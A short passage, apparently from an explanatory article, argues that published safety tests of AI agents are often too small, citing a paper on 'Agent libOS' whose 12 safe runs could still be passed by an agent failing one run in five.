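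Published tests are often much smaller. In *Agent libOS*'s main set of workflows with a real model, all 12 runs were safe. An agent that failed one run in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing 12 independent runs. The paper describes its results as specific to the model and provider it tested, so a company that uses another model would have to run its own tests.
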